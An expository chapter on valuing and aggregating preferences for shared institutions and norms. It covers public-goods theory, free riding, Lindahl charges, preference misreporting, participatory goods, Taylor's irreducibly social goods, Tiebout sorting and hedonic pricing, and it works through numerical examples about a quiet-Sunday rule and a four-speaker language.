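# Measuring and aggregating preferences over shared cultures, norms and institutions

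## Public goods, free riding and willingness to pay

A shared institution is a culture, norm, rule or organisation that a whole group lives under, so no member can have a different one alone. Examples are a town's official language, the customs of a workplace and a country's system of courts. Some people would pay a good deal of money to keep or change these institutions. We can learn little from markets about how much they would pay, because nobody sells customs or legal systems to individual customers.

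Economists study preferences for shared things with the theory of public goods, whose standard examples are national defence, street lighting and lighthouses. The American economist Paul Samuelson gave the theory a mathematical form in 1954 and traced it back through some 75 years of Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writing. The theory deals with two problems, which are that people gain by leaving others to pay for a shared good and by misreporting what it is worth to them.

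### Four kinds of good

A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. It is excludable if someone can keep non-payers from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* uses these two properties to sort goods into four kinds.

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private goods (food, clothes, flats) | Club goods (cinemas, sports clubs) |
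| **Non-excludable** | Common resources (fish stocks) | Public goods (national defence, clean air) |

A public good is one that a person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily stop others from using. Samuelson used arithmetic to distinguish it from a private good in a 1955 passage reproduced in *Social Goods*, KEI's collection of definitions. Individual portions of bread add up to the total supply, whereas each person's consumption of a public good equals the total.

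Few goods fit the definition perfectly. Hindriks and Myles (2013) point out in *Intermediate Public Economics* that a broadcaster can scramble a television signal, and that a state can exclude people even from national defence by deporting them. Exclusion depends on law as much as on technology. A fence, for example, makes land excludable mainly because courts will act against trespassers.

A norm or a legal order is usually a public good. If a street keeps its Sundays quiet, a new neighbour can enjoy the quiet without leaving less for others, and nobody can supply it to one house while withholding it from the next. In *The Organization of Economic Activity* (1969), Kenneth Arrow interpreted many customs and norms as unspoken agreements that supply what the price system cannot, with trust as his main example. People can hardly buy trust directly, yet without it they must pay for guarantees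 and sanctions, and they forgo many deals that would have benefited both sides. A gated resort, however, can charge for admission to its quiet, which makes the quiet a club good. Other shared institutions, such as a common language, are participatory goods, which consist of people doing something together and raise separate difficulties.

Non-excludability also affects people who would rather do without the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* observes that once a country has an army, everyone in it gets the level of defence produced, whatever level they wanted. According to the same entry, Thomas Hobbes relied on this feature in his argument for the state, because a sovereign's power applies to everybody or to nobody. A resident who dislikes the quiet Sunday can move away, but cannot stay and live under a different rule.

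The word "good" is therefore a little misleading. James Buchanan's definition in *Pure and Impure Public Goods* allows people's enjoyment of the good to be positive or negative. Murray Rothbard argued in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* that defence cannot be a "collective good" at all, because an absolute pacifist regards the local police as a detriment. That does not follow from the definition given earlier, which depends on whom the service reaches, not on whether they like it. But the pacifist example does show that a public good can have a negative value for some of the people who live with it, and any total has to include those negative values.

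### The quiet-Sunday rule

Three residents, A, B and C, must decide whether to adopt a quiet-Sundays rule for their street. The rule would cost 90 to run, mostly in wages for a warden. A would pay at most 80 for it, and B at most 70. C repairs motorcycles at the weekend and would need 40 in compensation to be no worse off, so the rule's value to C is minus 40.

The values sum to 80 + 70 − 40 = 110, which is more than the cost of 90, so adopting the rule is efficient even though no resident would pay 90 alone. A private good is worth providing to a buyer who values it at more than the cost of their unit. A quiet Sunday affects all three residents at once, so we compare its cost with the sum of their values. In general, a group should adopt a yes-or-no public good when Σvᵢ > c, where vᵢ is the value to person i, possibly negative, and c is the cost.

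Whether the rule is efficient depends on the standard, because C loses 40. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, so the rule alone is not one. But A and B together get 150 of value for 90, a gain of 60, so they could pay C 40 and still be 20 ahead. With that payment, the rule becomes a Pareto improvement. Without it, the rule passes only the weaker Kaldor-Hicks test, which requires that the winners could compensate the losers. As the Stanford entry on public goods notes, that is little consolation to losers who are never compensated, and most public goods do leave somebody worse off.

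### Free riding

Suppose A and B must each decide whether to contribute. Each pays 45 if both contribute, but a lone contributor pays all 90. The table shows each person's value minus payment and has the same structure as one in the Stanford entry.

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | A gains 35, B gains 25 | A loses 10, B gains 70 |
| **A does not pay** | A gains 80, B loses 20 | Both get 0 |

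A does better by not paying, whether B pays (80 against 35) or not (0 against −10). The same holds for B (70 against 25, and 0 against −20). Each therefore has a reason not to pay, and the street stays noisy even though both prefer both paying to neither paying. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. C is not shown in the table but loses 40 in every cell where the rule exists.

Free riding means enjoying a shared good while leaving its cost to others. Not every case works like the one in the table. If quiet were worth 100 to A, then A would rather pay the full 90 than go without, and B could enjoy the quiet without paying. The size of the group also matters. David Hume, whom the Stanford entry on free riding quotes, thought that two neighbours could easily agree to drain a shared meadow, because each sees that the project would fail if he didn't do his part, but he thought a thousand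 people could not, because each would look for an excuse to leave the burden to the others.

Laboratory experiments suggest that the prediction is too pessimistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on public goods describes a typical experiment, in which ten students receive €10 each and decide privately how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone puts in everything, each leaves with €20, but a student who keeps the €10 while the other nine give all of theirs leaves with €28. A purely self-interested student would therefore give nothing. Yet contributions tend to reach 40% to 60% of the total that would be best for the group. They fall when the group plays repeatedly, though never to zero, and rise when the players can talk face to face. One explanation is that many people contribute only as long as others do. So A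 and B may well contribute for a while, particularly if they talk in person, but voluntary payment still falls short of the efficient amount.

### Samuelson's condition

The residents could also choose the number of hours of quiet, q. Suppose each hour costs 9 to enforce. The marginal value of an hour of quiet is 9 − 0.2q to A and 8 − 0.2q to B, since both care less about extra quiet the more they have. C loses 4 for every hour.

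| Hours of quiet already in place | A | B | C | Sum | Cost per further hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | −4 | 13 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | −4 | 11 | 9 |
| 10 | 7 | 6 | −4 | 9 | 9 |
| 15 | 6 | 5 | −4 | 7 | 9 |

At five hours, more quiet is worth 11 an hour to the group and costs 9, so the residents should extend it. At fifteen hours it is worth only 7, so they should cut back. The efficient length is ten hours, where the value and cost of more quiet are equal. This is Samuelson's condition that the marginal values of everyone affected must sum to the marginal cost, or ΣMVᵢ(q) = MC(q). Over the ten hours, the residents' values total 80, 70 and minus 40 and the cost totals 90, as in the yes-or-no example.

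A buyer of a private good keeps buying until their own marginal value falls to the price. If A and B did the same here, they would buy no quiet at all, because the first moments are worth only 9 an hour to A, which just equals the cost, and less to B. Neither counts how the purchase would affect the other or C.

### Lindahl's personal charges

In 1919 the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl described a way to get individuals to choose the efficient quantity of a public good. Buyers of a private good face the same price and choose different quantities, but everyone must have the same quantity of a public good, so Lindahl let the price differ from person to person. Hindriks and Myles describe the procedure for two people. The government announces what share of the cost each person will pay, and each replies with the quantity they would want at that share. If the replies differ, the government adjusts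 the shares and asks again until both want the same quantity.

For the quiet Sunday, the charges that work are 7 an hour for A, 6 an hour for B and minus 4 an hour for C. At 7 an hour A wants ten hours, because any more quiet is worth less than that to A. At 6 an hour B also wants ten. C receives 4 an hour and loses 4 an hour, so C has no reason to object to any length. Over ten hours A pays 70, B pays 60 and C receives 40, so the net payment equals the cost of 90. A and B are each 10 better off than with no rule, and C is as well off as before. The charges satisfy Samuelson's condition automatically, because each one equals a person's marginal value and together they equal the marginal cost.

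When the only choice is yes or no, more than one set of charges can win everyone's agreement. Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti (2025), in *Public Goods, Social Alternatives, and the Lindahl-VCG Relationship*, give the example of an academic paper that costs its writer 4 and is worth 3 to one reader and 2 to another. Both readers will buy and the writer will write if the first reader is charged at most 3, the second at most 2, and the charges total 4. Nobody in their model dislikes the product, but the same reasoning extends to C. Charges of 75 and 65, with 50 going to C, would also win everyone's agreement to the quiet Sunday. The rule creates a surplus of 20, and Lindahl's principle does not determine how the residents divide it.

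Lindahl's scheme has well-known practical faults. Hindriks and Myles consider the work of announcing and adjusting a separate share for every person in a large economy "essentially insurmountable". Somebody would also have to exclude those who refuse to pay, which is difficult with a public good. Samuelson objected in 1955 that constructions like Lindahl's describe the final equilibrium but generally provide no way to find it. To set the charges, the government needs to know what the good is worth to each person, so it has to ask them.

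### Why people misreport

Suppose the residents' association collects a report from each person and adopts the rule if the reports sum to at least 90. It pays C the loss C reports and divides any remaining surplus equally between A and B by lowering their charges. If they honestly report 80, 70 and −40, A pays 70, B pays 60 and C receives 40.

If A reports 60 instead of 80, the reports sum to exactly 90, so the rule still passes. A pays 60 and gains 20, twice as much as before, while B's charge rises to 70 and B gains nothing. B could gain in the same way by reporting 50, and C by claiming a loss of 60. Each lie works if the other two people are honest. But if A and B both lie, the reports sum to 60 + 50 − 40 = 70, and the association rejects a rule that would have left the group 20 better off. Samuelson wrote in 1954 that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals",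 a passage that Delacrétaz and colleagues quote.

Making charges independent of reports does not help, because it encourages people to exaggerate. Suppose each resident pays 30 regardless of what they report. The rule then leaves A 50 better off and B 40 better off, while C loses 70 from the noise restrictions and the charge combined. C can block the rule by claiming a loss of 61 from the restrictions. A can respond by reporting a value of 200, which does not change A's charge, and the reports soon carry no information about anyone's values. Such a scheme can also lead a group to adopt something it should reject. In an example by Hindriks and Myles, a good that costs 1 is worth ¾ to one person and nothing to another, and each must pay ½ if it goes ahead. The first person reports a value of 1 and gets the good, gaining ¼ while the second person loses ½.

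Getting people to pay for a public good and getting them to say honestly what it is worth to them are separate problems. In the payoff table, A and B know each other's values, and still neither pays. A tax would solve that, because nobody could withhold a share. But a council that can tax may not know whether quiet is worth 110 to the street or 60, and so whether to tax for it at all. Economists call the second problem preference revelation, which means learning what a public good is worth to people who may gain by misreporting it. Solving the first problem can make the second worse, because a tax based on people's reports gives them a reason to misreport. Economists have designed rules that make honest reporting in people's interest, though these rules have drawbacks of their own.

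The arithmetic above shows that a person can gain by lying, but not that A, B and C would lie. How often people misreport their preferences is an empirical question. According to the Stanford entry on public goods, the economist Leif Johansen objected in 1977 that there is little evidence of people systematically misstating their preferences in elections, and that societies produce far more public goods than the theory of free riding would suggest.

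### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

The 80 and 70 in the example are amounts of willingness to pay (WTP), the most a person would give up to obtain a change. C's 40 is a willingness to accept (WTA), the least a person would take as compensation for a loss or for forgoing a change. In its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2024) uses both concepts to value the effects of regulation.

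Carson, Flores and Meade (2001) explain in *Contingent Valuation* that whether to measure willingness to pay or willingness to accept depends on who initially holds the right to the good. If noise is legal on the street today, the right questions are how much A and B would pay for quiet and how much C would accept to give up making noise. If quiet is already the rule and C wants to repeal it, the questions are how much A and B would accept to lose it and how much C would pay to be allowed to make noise. A's answers in the two cases can differ, because A cannot pay more than A can afford but could require any amount of compensation.

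The difference between willingness to pay and willingness to accept can decide the outcome. The Kaldor-Hicks criterion, as the EPA's glossary defines it, combines two tests. A change passes Kaldor's test if the winners would pay more for it than the losers would accept to put up with it. It passes Hicks's test if the losers would pay less to prevent it than the winners would accept to forgo it. Suppose that A and B together, after covering the cost, would pay up to 60 for the rule and would also need 60 to give it up, while C would need 70 to put up with it but could afford only 30 to stop it. The rule then fails Kaldor's test, because 60 is less than 70, and passes Hicks's, because 30 is less than 60. The agency's chapter on benefits, also from EPA (2024), uses "willingness to pay" for both concepts. That is convenient in a manual, but in a dispute over a long-standing custom the choice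 between them may matter more than anything else in the calculation.

Both measures also depend on wealth. A's 80 may reflect a rich person's mild wish, and B's 70 a poor person's desperate one. The sum of 110 is an amount of money, not a measure of strength of preference, and the EPA explicitly defines benefit-cost analysis as a comparison of net benefits that ignores how they are distributed.

Economists have two sources of evidence for such amounts. One is revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices. In an example from Hindriks and Myles, if otherwise similar homes cost more near a park, the difference indicates what buyers would pay for the park. Choices can also show attitudes to rules. Arrow noted that if a person spends resources to support a law on other people's behaviour, a strict reading of revealed preference implies that the behaviour affects that person's welfare.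 He was uneasy about this implication, and considered whether every preference about how others live should count in policy or whether some, in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, are illegitimate infringements of individual freedom. The figure of 80 may include both A's wish to sleep late and A's disapproval of Sunday work, and C might say that only the wish to sleep late belongs in the total.

A stated preference is one that economists infer from a person's answer to a question. For some values, there is no other evidence. The EPA's table of valuation methods lists several ways to estimate health and recreation benefits from behaviour, but lists only stated preference for nonuse value, the value a person places on something's existence apart from any use of it. A former resident who wants the street to keep its quiet Sundays buys nothing that would reveal this preference. An economist would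 have to ask, and the former resident could name any figure because they will never pay for the warden.

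## Goods that people can only enjoy together

In the quiet-Sunday example, each resident valued the rule at a fixed amount. A's 80 did not depend on how B felt about the quiet, so the three amounts could be added together. But the amount a speaker would give to keep a language alive depends on whether other people keep speaking it. The same is true of festivals, religions and many customs.

Philosophers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether all the value of such goods is value to individuals. Some hold that it is, even if a culture needs a whole community to exist. Others, most notably Charles Taylor, hold that part of a culture's value belongs to nobody in particular. If so, adding up what each person is willing to pay for the culture leaves that part out.

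### Street lights, telephones, conversation and culture

Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, takes street lighting as a classic public good, because a lamp helps every pedestrian, whoever put it up. Each pedestrian enjoys the light separately, so a woman walking home at midnight gets the same light on an empty street as on a crowded one. She may feel safer with other people around, but that benefit comes from their company rather than the lamp.

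A telephone is a network good because it is worth more to its owner when more people have one. The political theorist Jacob Levy, replying in Boston Review to an essay by Sabeel Rahman, points out that the users of such goods are still individual consumers who benefit from each other's consumption. His harder example is a bus service, where extra passengers make the ride less pleasant if the timetable is fixed, but may also make it worthwhile to run more buses, which improves the service for everybody. In both cases, other people matter as a means; for example, a caller who wants to know the train times loses nothing if a recording answers.

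*Rights and Participatory Goods* (Morauta 2005) gives the standard definition of a participatory good, which is a good that consists in an activity requiring more than one participant. When people chat in their native language, for example, the conversation itself is the good, or at least part of it, rather than a means of producing something else for them to consume. The activity must also be valuable apart from anything it produces, so two friends talking are enjoying a participatory good, but two people carrying a sofa upstairs usually are not.

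People also depend on others for the culture that gives their acts meaning. *La notion taylorienne de bien irréductiblement social* (Vuille 2013), a thesis on Taylor's idea, gives the example of waving a hand, which is a greeting only in a society where people treat it as one. The other people need not be present. A hermit can keep a vow of silence alone for thirty years, but the silence counts as keeping a vow only because some community has made and honoured vows.

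| Good | What other people contribute | What one person has without them |
|---|---|---|
| Street lighting | A share of the cost | The same light, at a higher price |
| Telephone | Somebody to call | A working device with no use |
| Conversation in one's native language | Part of the activity itself | No conversation |
| A culture that gives acts their meaning | The practices that make an act a greeting or a vow | Movements and sounds without that meaning |

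A single language can belong in several rows of the table. A salesman may want it to reach customers, while two old friends want to talk to each other in it. Morauta claims only that some aspects of friendship and of native speech are participatory. Marmor doubts that joint participation is essential to every communal good, since writers and readers of literature do quite different things.

Like most norms, a culture roughly fits the economist's definition of a public good, though it is partly excludable. Vuille observes that a state can keep people from much of what their culture offers by denying them education, political freedom or property. A culture also requires other participants, which the definition does not mention. One person could use a street light alone, even if providing it just for them would be wasteful, but a conversation needs at least two people.

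### Whether individuals can have a claim to a joint activity

The legal philosopher Denise Réaume coined the term "participatory good", according to *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy* (Goemans, 2018). *Can communal goods be human rights?* (Waldron, 1987) drew on an unpublished paper that Réaume had presented two years earlier. It examined the then fairly new proposal that peace, economic development and a healthy environment are human rights. According to Marmor, Waldron thought that goods such as fraternity or the conviviality of a party have worth to the members of a group "considered together". On this view, no single member's interest could justify placing duties on others, so individuals could have no right to such goods.

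This matters for measurement as well as for law. If a person had no interest of their own in a shared language, an economist would have no individual value to measure.

Morauta accepts the starting point that an individual cannot enjoy a participatory good on her own, which follows from the definition and which he calls the enjoyment condition. But he denies that it leaves individuals without rights. He and his opponents hold that a person has a right when there is enough justification for imposing duties on others that serve one of that person's interests. The justification can also draw on other people's interests. For example, a parent who cares for a severely disabled child may have a right to financial support that rests partly on the child's needs. Similarly, a speaker's claim could rest partly on what other speakers stand to lose.

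A harder problem is that a right to a conversation seems to oblige somebody to converse. Morauta agrees that one person's interest in speaking their native language is probably too weak to justify such a duty. A law may require everyone to use the official language, which may be someone's native language, but it doesn't require anyone to speak that person's native language, whatever that language is. But he sees no reason why such duties should be unjustified for every participatory good. Whether they are justified depends on how strong the interests are and how heavy the duties would be.

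Some philosophers object that duties to participate are impossible rather than too heavy, because a participatory good requires willing participants and nobody can have a duty to do something willingly. Morauta answers with the example of a jazz trio. The trumpeter is exhausted, has only a borrowed instrument, and plays solely because he owes it to the others and to the record label. The three still improvise together, and the session is a success. Morauta suspects that some joint activities keep their value whatever the participants' motives, but he allows that friendship may not be one of them.

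Individuals can also have what he calls conditional rights. A person has a conditional right to speak a language if they may speak it with anyone who chooses to join in, though nobody has to. The right to marry works the same way, since it does not oblige anyone to marry the person who holds it. Such rights are common and much easier to justify, because they only require others not to interfere.

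The trumpeter's case also suggests a limit to the compensation payments that economists rely on. A and B enjoyed their quiet Sunday no less for having paid C to accept it. Money would also get the trumpeter to the session, but the others might not get what they wanted from playing together. Similarly, a lonely man who pays someone to be his friend probably gets something other than friendship. So even where the winners could afford to compensate everyone who would rather not take part, the payment may destroy the good they wanted.

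Marmor agrees that individuals can have an interest in such goods but has a different worry about rights to them. People can enjoy a culture together only if many of them share the values that make it worth having. A duty to supply that culture would therefore include a duty to hold certain values, which he finds morally disturbing in a society committed to personal autonomy. He would accept duties to do things that promote a culture, so a council could tax residents to fund a language school without implying that they must love the language.

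### Taylor's argument

Taylor's essay "Irreducibly Social Goods" (1990) goes beyond joint activities to the culture behind them. Helfer and Camati (2019), in *Bens irredutivelmente sociais como pressuposto para a defesa de direitos coletivos*, describe his target as a form of utilitarianism with three assumptions: consequences determine the moral value of an action, satisfaction is the measure of consequences, and only individuals have satisfactions. It follows that "all goods are in the last analysis the goods of individuals", in a phrase of Taylor's that Vuille quotes. Taylor grants that this is true of dams and national defence. A dam saves one house, then another, and a list of the houses saved leaves nothing out. His argument that culture is different has three steps:

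1. Some acts and feelings are possible only against a background of shared meanings.
2. Those meanings belong to no individual.
3. The value of the culture that supplies them is therefore not a sum of benefits to individuals.

The first step relies on a distinction between "plain events", which need no such background, and "meaning events", which do. Helfer and Camati illustrate it with a Neolithic community that could not build a pyramid because it lacked the labour. Its members also could not call a neighbour sophisticated, but more labour would not have helped, because their language lacked the concept.

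Vuille thinks that Taylor conflates two cases. A greeting cannot take place without a convention that makes it a greeting. Courage is different, because a man who feeds a lion does something brave even if his society has no word for bravery. He only lacks a way to describe it. This correction is fair, but it does little to weaken Taylor's point about institutions. Weddings, verdicts, oaths and elections are like greetings in that they cannot exist without the relevant conventions.

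**The second step** draws on the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who distinguished a language as a shared code (*langue*) from particular acts of speech (*parole*). Every act of speech presupposes the code, and speakers continually remake it by speaking. An individual can introduce a new word, but it becomes part of the language only when others adopt it. Taylor applies the same account to roles, offices and laws. A judge's decision counts as a ruling because of a practice that she did not create and cannot alter alone.

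There is little reason to dispute this as an account of how meanings exist, but it does not address how they benefit people. In another essay, which Vuille quotes, Taylor himself separates the question of which factors we need to explain social life from the question of whether we can account for social goods as combinations of individual goods. Somebody can agree with him that no individual owns the meaning of an oath and still think that oaths are good only because of what they do for people.

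The third step therefore needs more support, and Taylor offers two further arguments. The first is that we can imagine flood protection without a dam, but we cannot imagine a particular kind of heroism or aesthetic experience without a culture in which it makes sense. Taylor concludes that the culture "is not a mere instrument of the individual goods", and that anyone who values those goods must value the culture for itself.

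Vuille replies that the same reasoning would make matter valuable in itself. Nobody can drink coffee or look at a painting without matter, and no substitute is conceivable, yet people who enjoy coffee do not value matter for its own sake. This refutes the claim that whatever is indispensable to a good must be good in itself. Taylor's defenders could say that a culture is part of the good and not just a precondition for it, as the other person's replies are part of a conversation. That seems plausible for a ritual, but it would make rituals participatory goods, and we have seen that individuals can have an interest in those.

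Taylor's other argument is about exclusion. He says that only technology and cost prevent a household from buying flood protection for itself alone. With enough money, he might surround his own property with a force field. He finds nothing similar conceivable for a culture, and concludes that a culture is "inherently social". Vuille objects that a despot can arrange a country's institutions so that only the ruling family benefits. This shows that the benefits of a culture can be very unequal. But Taylor is right that one person could not have a whole culture privately, because even the despot's court needs courtiers who know what a bow means. Once again, he has shown that a culture needs more than one person, which leaves open whether its value goes beyond what it is worth to those people.

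Vuille tests the conclusion by comparing the statement that our society values generosity with the statement that the members of our society value generosity. If the first meant more than the second, generosity would have some social value beyond its value to individuals. Vuille finds no difference between them, and it is hard to see one, at least for what a society values. What is *good for* a society might still be a different matter, and the argument there is about who benefits.

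### The individualist reply

Marmor replies that Waldron confused the thing that has a property with the people for whom the property is good. Only a party can be convivial, but its conviviality benefits the guests rather than the party. Likewise, democracy is a feature of a society, but it benefits the society's members. Something can also be good for a person as an individual even if that person cannot enjoy it alone.

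The reply argues convincingly that a good's needing a group does not imply that it benefits the group and not its members. It does not refute a weaker reading of Taylor, which Helfer and Camati take from the political theorist Ruth Abbey. On her account, friendship and similar goods benefit individuals, but people can create them only together, and it is a mistake to treat them as *merely* individual. Marmor could accept nearly all of this.

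In *Social Aesthetic Goods and Aesthetic Alienation*, Cross uses Sacred Harp singing to show what people overlook when they treat such goods as merely individual. This American tradition of group singing is named after an 1844 hymnal. The singers sit in four groups around a hollow square, facing one another, and take turns leading, with no audience. Cross thinks that explaining the practice by the pleasure each singer gets from the harmonies, as an individualist might, leaves out the value of making something together that no singer could make alone, and of helping to carry on a tradition. He adds that the singers do not care separately about the singing and the community, because each is part of what makes the other worthwhile.

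Cross's objection counts against explaining these goods with a short list of individual benefits. It does not show that anyone other than the singers benefits, and he describes these goods as part of what makes a person's life go well. An economist who priced the music and the company separately, then added the two, could miss much of what the singers value. Asking each singer what they would give up to keep the singing as a whole avoids that mistake.

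When it comes to adding up willingness to pay, Taylor and the individualists disagree only in an extreme case. Suppose that the last speakers of a language would all be just as happy speaking the majority language, that their descendants will never miss it, and that nobody elsewhere cares. Nobody would pay anything to keep the language, so total willingness to pay is zero. An individualist concludes that its disappearance would be no loss. On the strong reading of Taylor, something good would be lost, because certain ways of living and feeling would no longer be possible.

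Such pure cases must be rare. Usually some grandchild or distant linguist would pay something for the language to survive, and an individualist can count that as nonuse value. Taylor could answer that the linguist pays *because* the language is worth preserving, so the payment reflects its value but does not create it. Even if he is right, he gives no figure to add to the total. Helfer and Camati also complain that he gives no adequate criterion for deciding which collective demands deserve support. A council persuaded by Taylor would have to treat the language's survival as a separate reason and weigh it against the total by judgement.

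The disagreement remains even when money is not the measure. The economist Amartya Sen proposed judging how well people live by what they are able to do and be. Gore (1997), in *Irreducibly social goods and the informational basis of Amartya Sen's capability approach*, argues that this approach, too, requires judgements based only on the properties of individuals.

Levy objects to individual valuations on more practical grounds. He describes monuments, religious buildings and graduation ceremonies as communal goods, whose main purpose is to affirm a community. He thinks we misunderstand them if we ask each member, "What would you have been willing to pay for an admissions ticket?" A synagogue is meant partly to inspire devotion, so it helps shape the worshippers' later preferences. Rothfork makes a similar point about physics, music and sport in a set of teaching notes, *Charles Taylor, Philosophical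 Arguments (1995) Notes, Questions & Answers*. People learn what these are worth by giving years to them, and they change in the process.

An individualist can reply that private goods also shape people's preferences, since people acquire a taste for wine by drinking it. Still, surveys of a community's members before they built a synagogue and a generation later could give very different totals for its value, and the theory of public goods doesn't determine which to use. Levy also stresses that people may reject what a communal good stands for. Some residents would pay to keep a Confederate statue and others to remove it, and their disagreement is about the meaning it gives to the place they share.

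### A language with four speakers

Suppose a language has four remaining speakers. They live far apart and can meet once a week if somebody pays 72 for a hall and a minibus. Each speaker values the meeting at 10 for every other speaker who comes. With *n* speakers present, each has *n* − 1 others to talk to, so the total value is 10 × *n*(*n* − 1).

| Speakers present | Value to each | Total value | Cost | Equal share of cost |
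|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 120 | 72 | 18 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 72 | 24 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 72 | 36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

If all four come, the meeting is worth more than it costs. If only three come, it is not.

Suppose an interviewer asks each of the four speakers separately what they would pay to attend. A speaker who expects the other three to come will answer 30, one who expects only two others will answer 20, and one who expects nobody else will answer 0. All these answers are honest. If everyone expects two others, the answers total 80. That is above the cost, but it does not correspond to any possible meeting, because four people cannot each be in a room with exactly two others.

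The interviewer might instead ask how much value the group would lose if one speaker dropped out and the others carried on. The total would fall from 120 to 60, so the answer is 60 for each speaker. Adding the four answers gives 240, twice what the meeting is worth, because this method counts each conversation once for each of its two participants.

The interviewer gets the right total by describing a complete outcome and asking each of the four speakers, "What would you pay for a weekly meeting that all four of you attend, compared with no meeting?" Each speaker answers 30, so the sum is 120, which can be compared with the cost as in the quiet-Sunday example. Individual values for participatory goods can therefore be added up, provided that every value refers to the same group of participants.

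Predicting who will take part is harder. If all four speakers attend and split the cost equally, each pays 18 and is 12 better off. If one stays at home, the other three each pay 24 for something worth 20, so they would be better off at home too. The meetings will continue if all four expect everyone to attend, but stop if they expect somebody to drop out. A speaker who stays away isn't free riding, because they get no conversation. Marmor notes that simple coordination problems are typically solved once everybody knows what the others will do, whereas free-riding problems need some form of sanction. The speakers may face both problems, since one of them could attend every week and never pay for the minibus.

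The size of the group also affects how much each speaker's choice matters. Goemans distinguishes threshold actions, which are necessary to produce a participatory good, from surplus actions, which are not. With four speakers and a cost of 72, every person's attendance is a threshold action. If a fifth speaker turned up, any one of the five could stay away and the meeting would still be worth holding. Goemans uses the distinction to settle part of the dispute over rights, arguing that Réaume is right about threshold actions and Morauta about surplus ones. He concludes that groups as well as individuals should hold rights to participatory goods, and that minority languages whose speakers live among a majority should have standing to sue.

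In a large language community hardly anybody's choice is decisive, which creates a different problem for the interviewer. Helfer and Camati discuss Quebec, where the children of French speakers can attend public school only in French. They defend the rule as a small sacrifice for a goal that the society accepts, so long as it respects fundamental rights. An interviewer could ask each parent there what they would pay to be allowed to choose an English school while every other child stayed in a French one. Many might offer a good deal, because one child's departure would leave French as strong as before and might help that child's career. The same parents might pay even more to prevent a general move to English schools. Both answers would be honest and correct, but the sum of the first answers would give the government no information about whether to repeal the rule. To find that out, it would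 have to ask each parent to compare a Quebec where nearly all these children go to French schools with one where many of them do not.

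## What people's choices show about the institutions they live under

Economists usually prefer to learn what people want from what they do, because a choice requires giving something up and an answer to an interviewer often doesn't. Where people live, how much they pay for a house and which customs they follow all depend partly on shared institutions, so economists can try to estimate from these choices how much people value those institutions. This works fairly well for a town's parks and schools, but much less well for a country's culture or law. When people's choices depend on each other, this method can also make something people dislike look like something they want.

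### Moving to the town one prefers

Samuelson had argued that no market could determine how much of a public good to supply. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, accepted this for national governments but not for local ones. He pointed out that a family leaving a city for the suburbs compares towns by their schools, parks, beaches, police and taxes. If there are enough towns and they differ enough, each family can find one that suits it. Deciding whether to move then takes the place of deciding whether to buy something in a shop. Families don't have to report how much they value public goods, so they can't gain by misreporting it.

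In Tiebout's model, A and B would live in a town that taxes its residents to pay a warden, and C would live among people who don't mind motorcycles, so the three would not need to bargain over quiet Sundays.

The model has seven assumptions, and a national culture or legal order violates all of them to some degree.

| Tiebout's assumption about towns | A national culture or legal order |
|---|---|
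| People move freely and have settled preferences | Emigrants need another state's permission and leave family behind, and their home culture has shaped their preferences |
| They know how towns differ | An outsider can look up tax rates, but learns what a culture is like mostly by living in it |
| They have many towns to choose from | There are about 200 countries, and often only a few share a person's language |
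| Jobs do not limit the choice, as if everyone lived on dividends | Most people need work, and a lawyer's training loses much of its value abroad |
| One town's services do not affect other towns | Languages, religions and legal ideas cross borders |
| Each mix of services has an ideal town size, and other towns can copy the mix | Nobody can found a second Portugal for people who would like to live in one |
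| Towns below the ideal size recruit residents, and towns above it do the opposite | States admit and refuse people for many other reasons |

Tiebout knew that real towns do not meet these conditions exactly. For example, a town benefits when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease, and he thought that large effects like this might justify an authority covering more than one town. The model may not need such a strong assumption about what residents know. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* uses a survey of more than 500 households to argue that a minority of well-informed movers can put enough pressure on towns that everybody else benefits too.

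The cost of moving is a more serious problem. Tiebout described it as a cost of registering demand. Suppose C loses 40 from the quiet-Sunday rule and would have to spend 60 to move away. C stays, and an observer learns only that C loses less than 60 from the rule. The loss could be 59 or nothing, or C could like the rule. Someone who would have to give up a career and a language to emigrate might stay despite a very large loss, so staying reveals almost nothing about what they think of their country's laws.

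People who do move choose everything about a place at once. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (Nechyba, 2007) compares Tiebout's local governments to small firms that offer bundles of public goods and taxes. With hundreds of towns, an economist may find two that differ mainly in their schools. But a Dane who moves to Canada changes language, courts, climate and wages together, and we can't tell from the move which of them mattered. Tiebout also noted that people want to live near "nice" people. This greatly complicates choices between cultures, because the residents are much of what a newcomer is choosing, and each newcomer changes the culture a little for the next.

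### Reading values from house prices

Economists use hedonic pricing to separate the items in such a bundle. They treat the price of a house as a sum of amounts for its features, and estimate each amount by comparing many sales. Here are four invented ones:

| House | Bedrooms | Quiet-Sunday rule | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No | 200,000 |
| 2 | 3 | No | 240,000 |
| 3 | 2 | Yes | 212,000 |
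| 4 | 3 | Yes | 252,000 |

House 4 costs 52,000 more than house 1, but 40,000 of that pays for the extra bedroom, as houses 1 and 2 show. The formula that fits all four sales is

price = 120,000 + 40,000 × bedrooms + 12,000 × quiet,

where "quiet" is 1 if the street has the rule and 0 if it does not. Buyers therefore pay 12,000 for quiet Sundays. At an interest rate of 4%, that is 480 a year, or about 9 for each Sunday. A real study uses thousands of sales and many more features, and its main danger is a feature that the economist has left out. If quiet streets also tend to have better schools, some of the 12,000 is really for the schools.

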